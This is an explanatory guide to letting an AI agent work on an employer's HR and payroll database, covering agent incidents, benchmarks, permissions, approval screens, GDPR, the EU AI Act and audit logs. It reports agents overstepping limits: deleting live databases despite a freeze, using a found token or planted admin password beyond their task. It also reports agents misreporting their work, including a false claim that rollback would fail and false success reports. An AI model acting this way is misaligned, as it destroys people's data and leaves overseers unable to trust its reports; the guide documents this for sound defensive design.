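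Restoring a backup from early December corrects the salary column, but it doesn't recover the money. It also removes every legitimate change since then, such as new employees and new addresses, unless Tarnbrook can replay those changes separately. Dismissals are even harder to undo. If the agent had entered "unauthorised" for Joan's Thursday and Tarnbrook had dismissed her partly for that, correcting the row wouldn't give her the job back.

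Backups are still essential. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested 22 scripted mistakes on four kinds of database. Each database maker's documented basic backup recovered every row the researchers had marked for protection. However, the test included no legitimate changes between the backup and the mistake, and no payments. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restore, so Tarnbrook would have to check its logins as well as its data.

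### Live databases that agents have damaged

The best-known cases all involved systems other than HR. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent then reported that a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback system.

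The best-documented case of 2026 happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Both PocketOS and its hosting provider published accounts of it. In April a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a login problem while working in a test environment. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database's storage volume, which took nine seconds. The volume's backups were stored on the same volume.

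PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. Crane, PocketOS's founder, blames the provider, Railway, for offering no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the deletion took effect immediately. Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo deletions made on its website, and has since added the same delay for deletions requested by programs.

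Railway recovered the data from its own backups, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Until then, PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup. Crane found that the database restored from this older backup was missing newer customers whom the payment company Stripe was still billing. An employer that restored old payroll data could face the same mismatch with its bank.

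Kaya and colleagues describe a third case, in which a coding agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. They observe that in all three cases the agent's instructions failed to prevent the deletion, and that the data survived somewhere the agent couldn't reach. These were mass deletions, which people notice quickly, whereas a wrong salary for one employee could go unnoticed for months.

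### What access to bank details is worth

Criminals have already made money from write access to HR systems. Microsoft's 2025 report on "payroll pirate" attacks describes a group that took over staff accounts at US universities. People carried out these thefts with stolen logins, and the report doesn't mention any AI agents.

The group sent emails about illness on campus or staff misconduct, with links to pages that captured login details and one-time security codes. It then signed in to the victims' email accounts and Workday profiles and changed the bank accounts their pay went to. It set up email rules that deleted Workday's warnings about the change, and registered its own phone numbers to receive future security codes. Microsoft found that the group had compromised 11 accounts at three universities and used them to send similar emails to nearly 6,000 addresses at 25 universities. The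 attacks didn't exploit a flaw in Workday.

Microsoft gives no total for the money stolen, but its *Investigating Storm-2755* reports that a later campaign in Canada caused direct losses for employees and organizations. Each stolen login in these attacks gave access to one person's pay. Tarnbrook's agent can now change all 400 bank accounts, and the monthly payroll is about 1.4 million before tax.

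### How often agents change the wrong thing

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers list the changes that the user has authorized. They then calculate

unwanted changes = changes made − (authorized changes + necessary bookkeeping)

Here the minus sign means removing from the list of changes every one that was allowed. The 11 models made at least one unwanted change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The last column below covers the 45 tasks in which the request could refer to more than one thing, such as two emails with the same subject. The agent's instructions told it to ask in such cases, so any change before asking counts as a failure. These are six of the eleven models:

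| Model | Goal met | Unwanted change | Changed something without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 60.0% |

Across all the models, the failure rate on ambiguous tasks was 38.8%. These tasks resemble Greta's request about Maria Costa, although the benchmark has no personnel records and doesn't cover the newest models.

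In the same study, 12.8% of successful runs included an unwanted change. That figure overstates the problem for clear requests, because an ambiguous task can count as successful when it has no goal to meet. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%. At that rate, if Greta's agent successfully completed 100 clear requests a month, about four would include a change she hadn't asked for.

Kaya and colleagues ran six small open-weight models as agents on nine kinds of database. In one task, the agent was told to get a failing sales report working again, and in 19 of 612 runs it deleted sales records to do so. An agent might delete payroll records for the same reason if one employee's negative bonus stopped the monthly run.

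An agent's own report is a poor way to find such damage. Kaya and colleagues found that in at least a fifth of the damaging runs, the agent either wrote no report or wrote one that overlooked or denied the damage. In most of these runs, the agent had used up its turns before writing a report. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes an agent that tried to turn off an automatic email reply. It entered text in a field where the software treats any text as "on", so the reply stayed on, but the agent reported success and quoted the updated field as evidence. Both studies compare the database before and after the task, and Tarnbrook can do the same.

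### From the login to the saved change

Tarnbrook should start by giving the agent separate logins for reading and writing. Database permissions already distinguish the two operations, as in Fei and Yang's triples. While Greta is only asking questions, the agent uses the read-only login, so a misunderstanding can't change a record. The password for the write login must be kept where the agent can't read it. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a database table. Agents with restricted logins came across it in 106 runs and used it in 24 of them, mostly after the database had refused a change.

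A restricted write login isn't enough alone. In the scripted tests, the logins that database makers recommend blocked every attempt to drop a table but none of the six mass updates, because permission to update one row usually covers the others. A filter that looked for dangerous patterns, such as an update with no row condition, blocked all six. But the researchers wrote the filter and the scripted mistakes in the same week, and a condition like `WHERE employee_id > 0` would satisfy such a rule while still covering every employee.

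Giving the agent narrow operations is safer than letting it write its own SQL. Tarnbrook could give it `change_address(employee_id, new_address)` and `set_salary(employee_id, new_salary)`, and ordinary code would write the SQL. Neither operation can change 400 rows in one call. Both take an employee number instead of a name, so the software can make Greta choose between the two Maria Costas. An operation for recording absences could require a source for each reason, such as a form that Joan submitted, and leave the reason blank if there is no source.

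Before saving anything, the software should show Greta a preview of the affected rows. The database should produce this preview, since a model can write a valid query without knowing what it will do. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MongoBench*, argue that the usual tests miss this ability, and built 300 problems in which a model must predict exactly which records a query will match. A preview makes the prediction unnecessary:

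| Employee | Department | Salary now | Salary after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112, Maria Costa | Warehouse | 31,500 | 33,000 |
| 305, Maria Costa | Design | 68,000 | 33,000 |

A limit on how many rows an agent can change stops mistakes that nobody notices in the preview. A change for one named employee should affect one row, and a raise for the 60 warehouse employees should affect 60. The limit has to cover the whole task, or an agent could change 400 salaries one at a time.

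The software can enforce this limit with a transaction, a group of changes that the database saves together or not at all:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE compensation SET salary = salary * 1.03;
-- the database reports 400 rows; the limit is 60
ROLLBACK;
```

If an agent changes 400 salaries in one database transaction, `ROLLBACK` can restore the old values until the transaction is saved. Ordinary code, not the model, should decide whether to save the transaction or cancel it. On some database systems, certain commands can't be cancelled this way. Kaya and colleagues found that PostgreSQL and SQLite restored a dropped table after a rollback, but MySQL and MariaDB did not, because they save automatically before dropping a table.

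A transaction also locks the rows it has changed, so it can't stay open overnight while somebody decides. For changes that need approval, the software can store the proposal in a separate table and apply it later. Before applying it, the software should check that the rows still have the values shown in the preview. If the agent alters the proposal after approval, the approval should lapse.

### A second person who reads the change

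Someone other than Greta should approve changes involving bank accounts, salaries or dismissals. Accountants call this segregation of duties. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating business agents, includes it in its checks for finance agents, along with approval thresholds and rollback support. At Tarnbrook the approver might be the finance manager, who would need permission to see the affected rows.

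The approval step gives little protection if the finance manager doesn't read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

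Anthropic was arguing for that automatic check, which is part of its own product, and the testers had no data to lose, so a payroll manager might be more careful. But other research also points to a problem with frequent approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't explain what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that people who keep approving may be doing so from habit or fatigue, not because they trust the agent more.

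Anthropic's figures from real use suggest that agents should ask for approval less often and about larger decisions. Users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of an agent's proposed plans. The rejections show that users don't approve every plan automatically, but they don't measure how well people detect danger, because some users probably just wanted a different plan.

The content of the request matters as well. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge 12 proposed actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

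| What the approver saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Adding information clearly helped. Whether arranging the same facts around the consequence also helped is less certain, since the adjusted difference from the full log could be anything from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions. People may well pay less attention in an office, where almost every request is legitimate.

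The finance manager's screen should therefore quote Greta's request and show the preview table, with the number of rows at the top. It should also state the consequence in one sentence, such as "Two people's pay will change on 18 December." *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action can be undone. For payroll, that means giving the time the payment file goes to the bank. Address changes can go through without approval, so the manager sees a few important requests a week instead of dozens a day.

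### Asking the employee

A finance manager can't tell from a preview of the change whether an employee asked for a new bank account, because a genuine request and a fraudulent one change the same field. Someone has to check with the employee by some means other than replying to the email that made the request.

An email to her work address isn't safe either, since the university attackers deleted such messages before their victims could read them. A text to the number in her profile could also fail if a thief has just changed it. Tarnbrook should call a number that was on file well before the request, or have her supervisor, Piotr Wrona, ask her in person whether she requested a change to her payroll details. He doesn't need to see the account number for that.

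The same step can catch the other wrong entries. If the HR system automatically sends each employee a notice of any change to their record, the designer Maria Costa learns of her pay cut before payday, and Joan can object to the invented counselling appointment. A notice is enough for these changes, but a new bank account should stay inactive until the employee confirms it. If Joan hasn't answered by 18 December, Tarnbrook pays her old account. If she has closed that account, the bank will normally return the money, whereas a payment to a thief may be impossible to recover.

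## Employers' legal duties and the audit trail

If a thief diverts Joan Birtles's December pay, Tarnbrook has a legal problem as well as a missing payment, because somebody has altered her personal data without authority. If the company is in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may require it to report this to a regulator within 72 hours. The report has to describe what happened, so Tarnbrook needs a reliable record of what its agent read, changed and sent.

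Tarnbrook can't shift responsibility for personnel data to its agent. *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a report on agents by the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, points out that agents aren't legal entities and that the organization using one stays responsible for the data. Under the GDPR, Tarnbrook is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data. A company that hosts the model and handles the data only on Tarnbrook's instructions is a processor, and needs a contract that binds it to those instructions.

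Regulators have only begun to apply these rules to agents. The ICO published its report in January 2026 as early thinking, not formal guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. The report concerns the UK's version of the GDPR, which is still very close to the EU's. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, followed in February with *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The AEPD expects the controller to design and document the agent's data flows, according to Iglesias's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, planned to publish joint guidelines with the European Commission in 2026 on how the AI Act and data-protection law fit together, according to its *Annual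 Report 2025* (2026).

### What the GDPR requires

Purpose limitation means that an employer collects data for a stated purpose and doesn't reuse it for an incompatible one. Joan told payroll about her counselling to get sick pay, so Piotr Wrona's agent may not use that information in her review. The rule also bars Greta Lund from reading a neighbour's salary out of curiosity, which Tarnbrook's permissions let her do. The ICO warns that employers may state an agent's purpose too broadly, to cover anything it might end up doing. For example, "HR support" would justify almost any query, while a narrower purpose such as "answering employees' questions about their own leave" would give the agent no reason to open `reviews`.

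Data minimisation limits the data to what the purpose requires. The ICO compares it to least privilege, and says employers shouldn't give an agent access to data just because it might be useful later. Some of the organisations it consulted objected that agents with little access can do little. That is true, but an employer can still give an agent the data each task needs. A leave balance needs only a count of days, so the query shouldn't have also fetched records of Joan's migraines, even though she was the one asking.

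The accuracy principle applies to the "counselling" entry that the agent invented for the day of Joan's burst pipe. She has a right to have it corrected, and Tarnbrook must normally pass the correction on to anyone it sent the entry to. The ICO is particularly concerned about agents with memory, because one wrong item can affect many later decisions. Correcting the `absence` table doesn't correct a note that the agent has saved elsewhere.

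The GDPR forbids the use of health data, trade union membership and a few other kinds of data unless a listed exception applies, such as carrying out duties under employment law. Working out sick pay can justify Greta's access to the reason for an absence, but it doesn't justify giving the same access to an assistant that every manager uses. The ICO adds that an agent may infer such data without being asked, as Piotr's agent did when it suggested that a pattern of missed mornings might be due to chemotherapy. An employer must then have a legal ground for the inference and tell staff about it, or prevent it by technical means. Tarnbrook has no legal ground for inferring illnesses, so it must prevent its agents from doing so.

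The GDPR also requires security appropriate to the risk. It lists encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) as possible measures, but leaves the choice to the employer. An employer that relied on an instruction in the agent's prompt to keep salaries private would have trouble defending that choice, since researchers have repeatedly found models breaking such rules and most databases can enforce the same rules directly.

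An employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. European regulators have published nine signs of high risk, and usually consider two enough to require an assessment. Tarnbrook's agent meets at least three: it handles sensitive data, uses new technology and processes data about employees, whom the regulators consider vulnerable because they depend on their employer. In the assessment, the employer describes the processing, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. For Tarnbrook, this means listing the tables and folders the agent can reach, the logins it uses, and everywhere a copy ends up, including the model host, the agent's memory and the logs.

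### Consent from someone who needs the job

Tarnbrook probably can't settle these issues by having staff tick a consent box. Under the GDPR, consent counts only if the person gives it freely, which is unlikely between employer and employee, according to the EDPB's 2020 guidelines. Joan may fear that a refusal will count against her, regardless of the form's wording.

Consent is also impractical. Joan can withdraw it at any time, and Tarnbrook would then have to stop using her data in the agent and, in most cases, delete what it had gathered with her consent. The ICO expects agents' complicated data flows to make this harder. Joan's consent also does not cover Hamid Sael, whose absences the agent reads to check whether she can take a week off in August.

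An employer normally has a better legal basis than consent for using personnel records. It needs salary data to fulfil the employment contract and tax data to obey the law. For an agent that only makes HR work easier, the employer can claim a legitimate interest, but must weigh it against the interests of its staff, who may object. Using health data also requires one of the special exceptions. Consent might work for an optional extra, such as letting the agent remember an employee's Thursday appointments when it plans shifts, but only if the employee can decline and still get a reasonable shift by asking a person.

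### When an internal disclosure is a breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads, by accident or unlawfully, to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The data doesn't have to leave the company. There was very probably a breach when the agent showed Joan her warehouse colleagues' salaries, because Tarnbrook's rules withhold them from her. Tarnbrook could argue that she had permission to open the folder, but Greta saved the spreadsheet there by mistake, and the definition covers accidents.

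Whether Tarnbrook must report it is a separate question. An employer has to notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. It has to keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report. The earlier incidents would probably come out like this:

| Incident | Breach? | Who must be told |
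|---|---|---|
| The agent reads 400 bonuses to correct one, and shows nobody | Probably not, but it violates data minimisation | Nobody |
| Joan sees her colleagues' salaries | Yes | Nobody, if she alerts Greta and keeps them to herself; the regulator, if she posts them in the team chat |
| Ines Falk reads about Joan's counselling | Yes | The regulator, and perhaps Joan |
| A stranger receives Joan's pay | Yes | The regulator and Joan |

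The deadline for the breach notice is 72 hours after the employer becomes aware of the breach. If Greta finds the spreadsheet on Tuesday at ten, Tarnbrook has until Friday at ten. Tarnbrook has to estimate in the notice how many people and records the breach affected, though it can send details later as it learns them. The spreadsheet was open to all staff for more than two years, so Tarnbrook has to find out who opened it and which of the agent's answers used it, which it can do only from logs.

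In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only of high-risk breaches. As of July 2026, the amendments still had to go through the EU's legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Under the proposed threshold, Tarnbrook might not have to report the breach even if Joan had posted the salaries.

### The EU AI Act and HR agents

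The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many used in employment. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, attributes the delay to the technical standards companies need not being ready. By then the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

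Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. Agents may not stay exempt for long, because a vendor that replaces the underlying model every few months and keeps adding tools could find it hard to argue that the design has stayed the same.

The Act covers AI intended for recruitment, for decisions on working terms, promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring or evaluating workers. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples, which the Commission published for consultation in May and may still change. Applied to Tarnbrook, they suggest the following:

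| What the agent does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Tells Joan her leave balance | Probably not, since it decides nothing |
| Refuses her leave request | Yes |
| Ranks applicants for Hamid | Yes |
| Rates warehouse staff by orders packed per hour | Yes |
| Assigns forklift work by permit and availability | No |
| Reminds Piotr that a fixed-term contract is ending, without suggesting a decision | No |
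| Warns Greta, and nobody else, that an email has the wrong recipient | No |

A system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so adding a human approver doesn't take it out of that class. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't either. If one agent collects absences, another summarizes reviews and a third recommends promotions, the European Commission would treat the three as one system. There is an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but it doesn't cover systems that profile people.

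The vendor states a system's intended purpose, but employees may use it for something else. For example, an employer might buy a general assistant to answer leave questions, and Piotr might ask it to rank his staff for redundancy. Under the Act, an organization that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the vendor's duties, which are much heavier than a user's. Tarnbrook therefore needs a rule about such requests and software that enforces it.

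An employer using a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, tell workers and their representatives before introducing it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The GDPR applies to all of Tarnbrook's agents today, whether or not they are high-risk.

### California

California's privacy law, the CCPA, has fully covered employees' data since 2023, but only at larger businesses, such as those with yearly revenue above roughly $27 million. These employers must tell staff what data they collect and why, and their use of it must be reasonably necessary and proportionate. They don't need a legal basis like those in the GDPR. Employees can ask to see, correct and delete their data, with exceptions.

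The state's rules on automated decisions, which employers must follow from January 2027, cover hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. They apply only if the technology replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. A system can fall outside the rules if a manager understands the agent's output, considers other information and has the authority to decide differently. Having such a manager does not change the system's classification under the EU's AI Act.

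The law on Joan's case and the spreadsheet also differs between the two jurisdictions. California's breach law covers a list of data types that includes medical information and social security numbers but not salary. It makes an exception when an employee obtains data in good faith for the employer's purposes and doesn't misuse it. This exception would probably cover Ines, who read about Joan's counselling in a work email. Since January 2026, employers have had 30 days to notify the people affected when the law applies.

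### Pay that employers must disclose

So far Tarnbrook has treated colleagues' pay as secret, but that is only partly correct in the EU. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to adopt the Pay Transparency Directive into national law. The directive gives workers the right to ask for the average pay, broken down by sex, of people doing the same work or work of equal value. The employer has up to two months to answer.

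Joan asked the agent how her pay compared with other people's in the warehouse. The agent was wrong to disclose individual salaries, but telling her she could see only her own pay would also have been a bad answer, since she has a right to the average pay for her category. The agent could have explained this and passed her request to Greta.

Small categories cause the same problem as `average_pay`, because Joan could work out a colleague's salary if they were the only two women who do stock counts. The directive lets member states restrict such figures to workers' representatives, the labour inspectorate or an equality body, which can advise Joan whether she has a claim without telling her the figures. Tarnbrook must check whether its country has chosen this option, because the directive doesn't require it.

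Personal data disclosed under these rules may be used only for equal pay purposes, so an agent shouldn't save it to memory and bring it up when a manager plans bonuses. Tarnbrook must also tell applicants the starting salary or its range, and may not ask what they earned before. The earlier precautions against revealing the designers' pay range to an applicant therefore protect very little in the EU, though individual designers' salaries remain confidential.

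In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees when they discuss pay with one another. It excludes supervisors, so it might not cover Piotr. California also forbids employers to stop staff from disclosing their own wages. Neither law requires Tarnbrook to open its payroll table, but both limit what its filters may block. Tarnbrook could break the law if its software stopped Joan from telling Hamid her own salary in the company chat, even if the software was meant to protect privacy.

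### What a useful log records

On 2 December Piotr asks his agent when Joan will be away next week. A useful log entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 2 December 2026, 09:14 |
| Who asked | Piotr Wrona |
| Whose authority | Piotr's, used by `hr-agent` |
| Purpose | Warehouse rota, 7–11 December |
| Query | `start_date`, `end_date` from `absence` |
| Rows | Two, both about employee 217 |
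| Recipients | Piotr; the model host |
| Policy decision | Dates allowed under line-manager rule 7; request for `reason` refused |

The entry lists the columns and the employee but leaves out the dates. An engineer's trace, which copies whatever the model received, would contain far more of Joan's data but might not include the rule that allowed the query. The last field shows that the agent also tried to read the reason for her absence and was refused. Such refusals can reveal a badly designed agent or a curious manager before any data leaks.

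The gateway or the database, rather than the agent, should write the audit entry, because agents sometimes report work they haven't done. The agent must not be able to edit the entry. If the agent uses a service account, its software has to pass on the user's name, or the database log will show only `hr_agent`.

### "Who has seen my file?"

Suppose Joan hears a colleague mention her counselling and asks Tarnbrook who has looked at her absence records. The GDPR gives her a right to her data and to information about its use, normally within a month. The ICO expects this right to become harder to exercise as agents pass data among more systems.

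The EU's Court of Justice ruled on almost the same question in 2023. An employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S, who was also a customer, learned that colleagues had consulted his customer data, and asked who had done so, when and why. The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes, but generally not to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed them to exercise his rights. Even then, the employees' own rights had to be taken into account.

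Tarnbrook should therefore be able to tell Joan that a manager's agent read her dates on 2 December to plan a rota, and that payroll read the reasons for her sick pay. It would also have to tell her about the email to Ines. The ruling concerned staff who followed instructions, so Joan would have a stronger case for learning the name of someone who looked her up out of curiosity.

To answer Joan, Tarnbrook has to search the log by the person whose record the agent read, but most logs list events by user. Group queries make this difficult. When the agent calculates average warehouse pay, it reads 60 rows, including Joan's, but a log entry that stores only `department = 'Warehouse'` doesn't identify her. Tarnbrook would have to reconstruct who worked there that day, so the software should store the employee numbers. It should also store the file and passage for document searches, and the actual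 recipient for messages.

### A log about the people who ask

The audit log also collects data about the staff who use the agent. An employee might ask how much notice she has to give, how maternity pay works, or how to file a grievance against her manager. Anyone who reads those questions can guess that she wants to leave, is pregnant, or is in a dispute with her manager. A request for average pay by sex could suggest that she is preparing a claim. Without the agent, she might have asked someone she trusted in HR, which would have left no searchable transcript.

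An investigator usually needs to know what the agent read, not how Joan phrased her question. Tarnbrook can keep the wording separately and delete it after, say, 30 days, unless someone has reported an incident. It can keep the structured entries for a year, with employee numbers instead of names. Managers shouldn't be able to open the log. A data protection officer, who monitors compliance inside a company, could search it with a second person in response to a specific complaint, and the software should record those searches too.

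The ICO suggests that companies may need a separate system, possibly another agent, to monitor the logs, because people can't keep up with the volume. That system would see traces of everyone's files and questions. Under the Commission's draft, AI that an employer uses only to meet a legal obligation or protect company assets doesn't count as monitoring workers. If Tarnbrook also used the monitoring system to find out who asks HR too many questions or works too slowly, it would be operating a high-risk system. In Germany, the company may need its works council's agreement before it starts logging, because the courts apply the council's right of approval to any technology capable of monitoring staff, whatever the employer intends.
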